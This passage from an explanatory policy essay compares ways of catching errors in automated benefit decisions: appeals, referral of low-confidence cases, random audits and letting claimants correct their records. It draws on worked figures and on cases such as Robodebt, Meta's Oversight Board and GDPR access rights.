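The 70 percent for appeals is higher than the careful reviewer's 40 percent because a claimant can bring new evidence, as Bee did with the car's registration number. If the official only rereads the same file and catches 40 percent, appeals correct 60 errors instead of 105. Green doubts that review on request improves many decisions, because people are bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes. That objection is weaker when the claimant points out the mistake and brings proof.

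### People who do not appeal

Half of the wrongly refused families in this example never appeal. Green objects to review on request because it puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. They may not have understood the letter, or even received it. They may be ill, afraid of officials or unable to miss a day's work. Some will assume that the computer must be right.

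Suppose 150 of the 300 wrongly refused families have help from a charity or a confident relative. If 80 percent of them appeal, and 20 percent of the other 150 do, the agency still gets 150 appeals. But 84 of the families with help get their benefit, compared with 21 of those without. The success rate on appeal is 70 percent for both groups, so the agency's statistics would not reveal the difference.

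The number of appeals can also be much lower. If families appealed at the 5 percent rate that Cigna expected for its PxDx refusals, 15 of the 300 would appeal and about ten would win. An agency could increase the number of appeals by writing clearer letters, accepting appeals by phone, paying for independent advice, and continuing existing benefits until it decides the appeal.

Successful appeals do not necessarily correct the system either. Laux cites Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In one 2022 case, Meta had put a cartoon about the Colombian police into a bank of images that its software removed automatically. The board found that 215 people had appealed against the cartoon's removal and 98 percent had won, but Meta left the image in the bank until the case reached the board. Robodebt likewise continued while a tribunal rejected its method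 in case after case. Whenever an appeal succeeds, the agency should therefore have to look for other people with the same problem.

### Referring uncertain cases

Software can often estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong and refer the least certain cases to a person. In the table, the 1,000 least certain claims contain 300 of the 500 errors, divided between refusals and payments in the same proportion as all 500. The careful reviewer spends 200 hours on these claims, corrects 120 errors and adds seven. This takes about a tenth of the time needed to review every claim and gives a slightly better result.

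It works only if the software gives low confidence scores to the cases it is likely to get wrong. If those 1,000 claims contained only 50 errors, the number expected if they were picked at random, the reviewer would correct 20 and introduce nine or ten new ones. A system that matches names may give a very high score to a false match between two people with similar names. Nobody would then see a case like Bee's unless the person affected appealed.

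Agencies can test this by also checking some high-confidence decisions. They could also refer cases to a reviewer when the stakes are high, such as when a refusal would leave a family without food. Reviewers would then see more correct decisions, but the errors they found would matter more. An agency that refers only uncertain cases still decides the rest by machine alone, so under the GDPR it needs an exception under Article 22 and must provide the safeguards that exception requires.

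### Random audits

An auditor who investigates a random sample of claims finds errors that neither the software nor the claimant noticed. The auditor in the table spends two hours on each of 200 claims, or 400 hours in total, and finds about ten errors. The purpose of such an audit is to discover what is wrong with the system, and it is a very inefficient way to help individuals.

If four of the ten errors came from confusing people with similar names, the same fault might have caused about 200 of the 500. The agency could fix the matching rule and reopen every refusal that relied on a weak match. That would take more time, but it would help families who had never complained.

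If an auditor finds ten errors in a sample of 200 claims, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4 to 9 percent. A fault that affects 2 percent of claims has a 98 percent chance of appearing in the sample, while one that affects ten families in 10,000 has only an 18 percent chance. The audit can therefore miss faults that affect small groups, such as people whose names follow an unusual pattern, unless the auditor deliberately includes more people from those groups.

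Auditors need independence as well as time. Laux warns that private auditors hoping for more work may go easy on the companies that hire them, and suggests rotating the auditors. Laux also suggests letting oversight providers compete, which could improve their skills. But if the agency chooses the provider, competition may favour the most lenient one. Letting a court or parliament choose the auditor would reduce that risk.

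### Seeing and correcting the record

Many wrong decisions rest on a fact that the person affected could quickly correct. In the table, the agency writes to each of the 2,000 families it is about to refuse, shows them the facts it relied on and gives them time to reply. Of the 300 wrong refusals, 200 rest on a false record. Of the 2,000 families, 300 reply. Officials spend half an hour on each reply and correct 100 wrong refusals. If Telangana had sent Bee such a letter in 2016, with the car's registration number on it, she might have kept her card while the state checked the match.

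European law gives people part of this. Under the GDPR they can ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. The Court of Justice strengthened the right of access in 2025, when it ruled that an Austrian woman refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. A company that claims trade secrets must let a court or regulator weigh that claim. Telangana could have given Bee such an explanation without releasing its source code. The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision.

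People usually have to ask before they can benefit from these rights, so the rights miss many of the same people that appeals miss. An agency reaches more of them if it sends them the record before it decides. Britain's tax authority now does something similar with Child Benefit.

The Digital Omnibus could make data requests easier to refuse. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows that the Commission wanted to treat requests as abusive if people used the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The Council's February draft would instead require the organisation to show that the person intended abuse, for example by making a request in order to demand money for withdrawing it. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that Uber drivers used data access requests to defend their employment rights, and that a European Trade Union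 Institute study found the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Under the Commission's wording, a company might argue that a driver looking for evidence in a dismissal dispute was not protecting their data.

Correcting data does not help when the data are right and the rule is wrong, as with Robodebt's averaging and the Dutch repayment rule.

The arrangements can be combined. If the agency first lets families correct the record, 200 families remain wrongly refused. If 100 of them appeal, along with 200 families whom it refused correctly, officials correct another 70 errors. That leaves 330 errors after 450 hours of work, compared with 395 after 2,000 hours of reviewing every decision. But people who did not answer the first letter are less likely to answer the second. If only 50 of the wrongly refused families appeal, 365 errors remain, and most of the families still without their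 benefit will never have contacted the agency, so somebody has to find them through an audit or a visit.
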